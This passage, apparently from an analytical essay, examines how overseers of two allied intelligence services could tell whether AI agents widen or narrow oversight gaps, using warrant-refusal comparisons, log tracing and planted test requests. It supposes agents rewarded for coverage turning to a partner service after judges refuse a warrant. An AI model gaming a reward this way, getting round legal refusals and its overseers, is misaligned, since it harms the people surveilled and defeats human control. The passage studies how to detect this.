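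Overseers have at least created a place to discuss the problem. After its 2024 meeting, the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council set up networks of members to deal with subjects including technology, law and inspections, and in 2025 it gave each network specific tasks. These networks could agree on what a log should contain before the services design one, though the council's public summary mentions no work on logs.

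### Observations that would favour each side

An overseer in A could test for the effect of a coverage reward using only files held in A. It would select 1,000 people for whom judges had refused a warrant and check how many appeared in B's material within the next month. It would then do the same for 1,000 similar people for whom A's service had never sought a warrant. If 2% of each group appeared, there would be little sign that the agent was turning to B after a refusal. If 15% of the first group and 2% of the second appeared, the overseer would have strong grounds to suspect that it was. There might be a lawful explanation, such as B already watching the people A found most suspicious, so the overseer would need to read a sample of the files.

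Several other findings would support the argument that AI systems would widen the gap. An agreement might treat a few seconds without an objection as consent. Inspectors might find that nobody could trace the origin of the scores in use, or that searches had continued after a warrant expired. The number of automated requests might grow a hundredfold while the number of reviewers stayed the same. It would be particularly worrying if a service measured its AI agents by coverage and had no record of how often partners refused their requests.

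The best evidence that AI systems were narrowing the gap would be for an overseer to pick a request at random and trace it from the analyst's question to the partner's last use of the answer. A published case in which someone found out why two logs disagreed would also be strong evidence, because it would show that comparing logs had worked on a real fault. So would regular figures on how many requests the software had blocked, if planted test requests confirmed that it blocked the right ones. A law that let overseers read a partner's log would remove the main legal obstacle, though the log would still have to be complete.

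A fall in the number of violations would be harder to interpret. If A's reviewers used to find an improper request every 17 days and now find one every three months, the agent may have improved. Or A's service may have stopped sending those requests because B's agent now runs the searches itself and sends back the results. A's overseer would have to see B's log to find out which.
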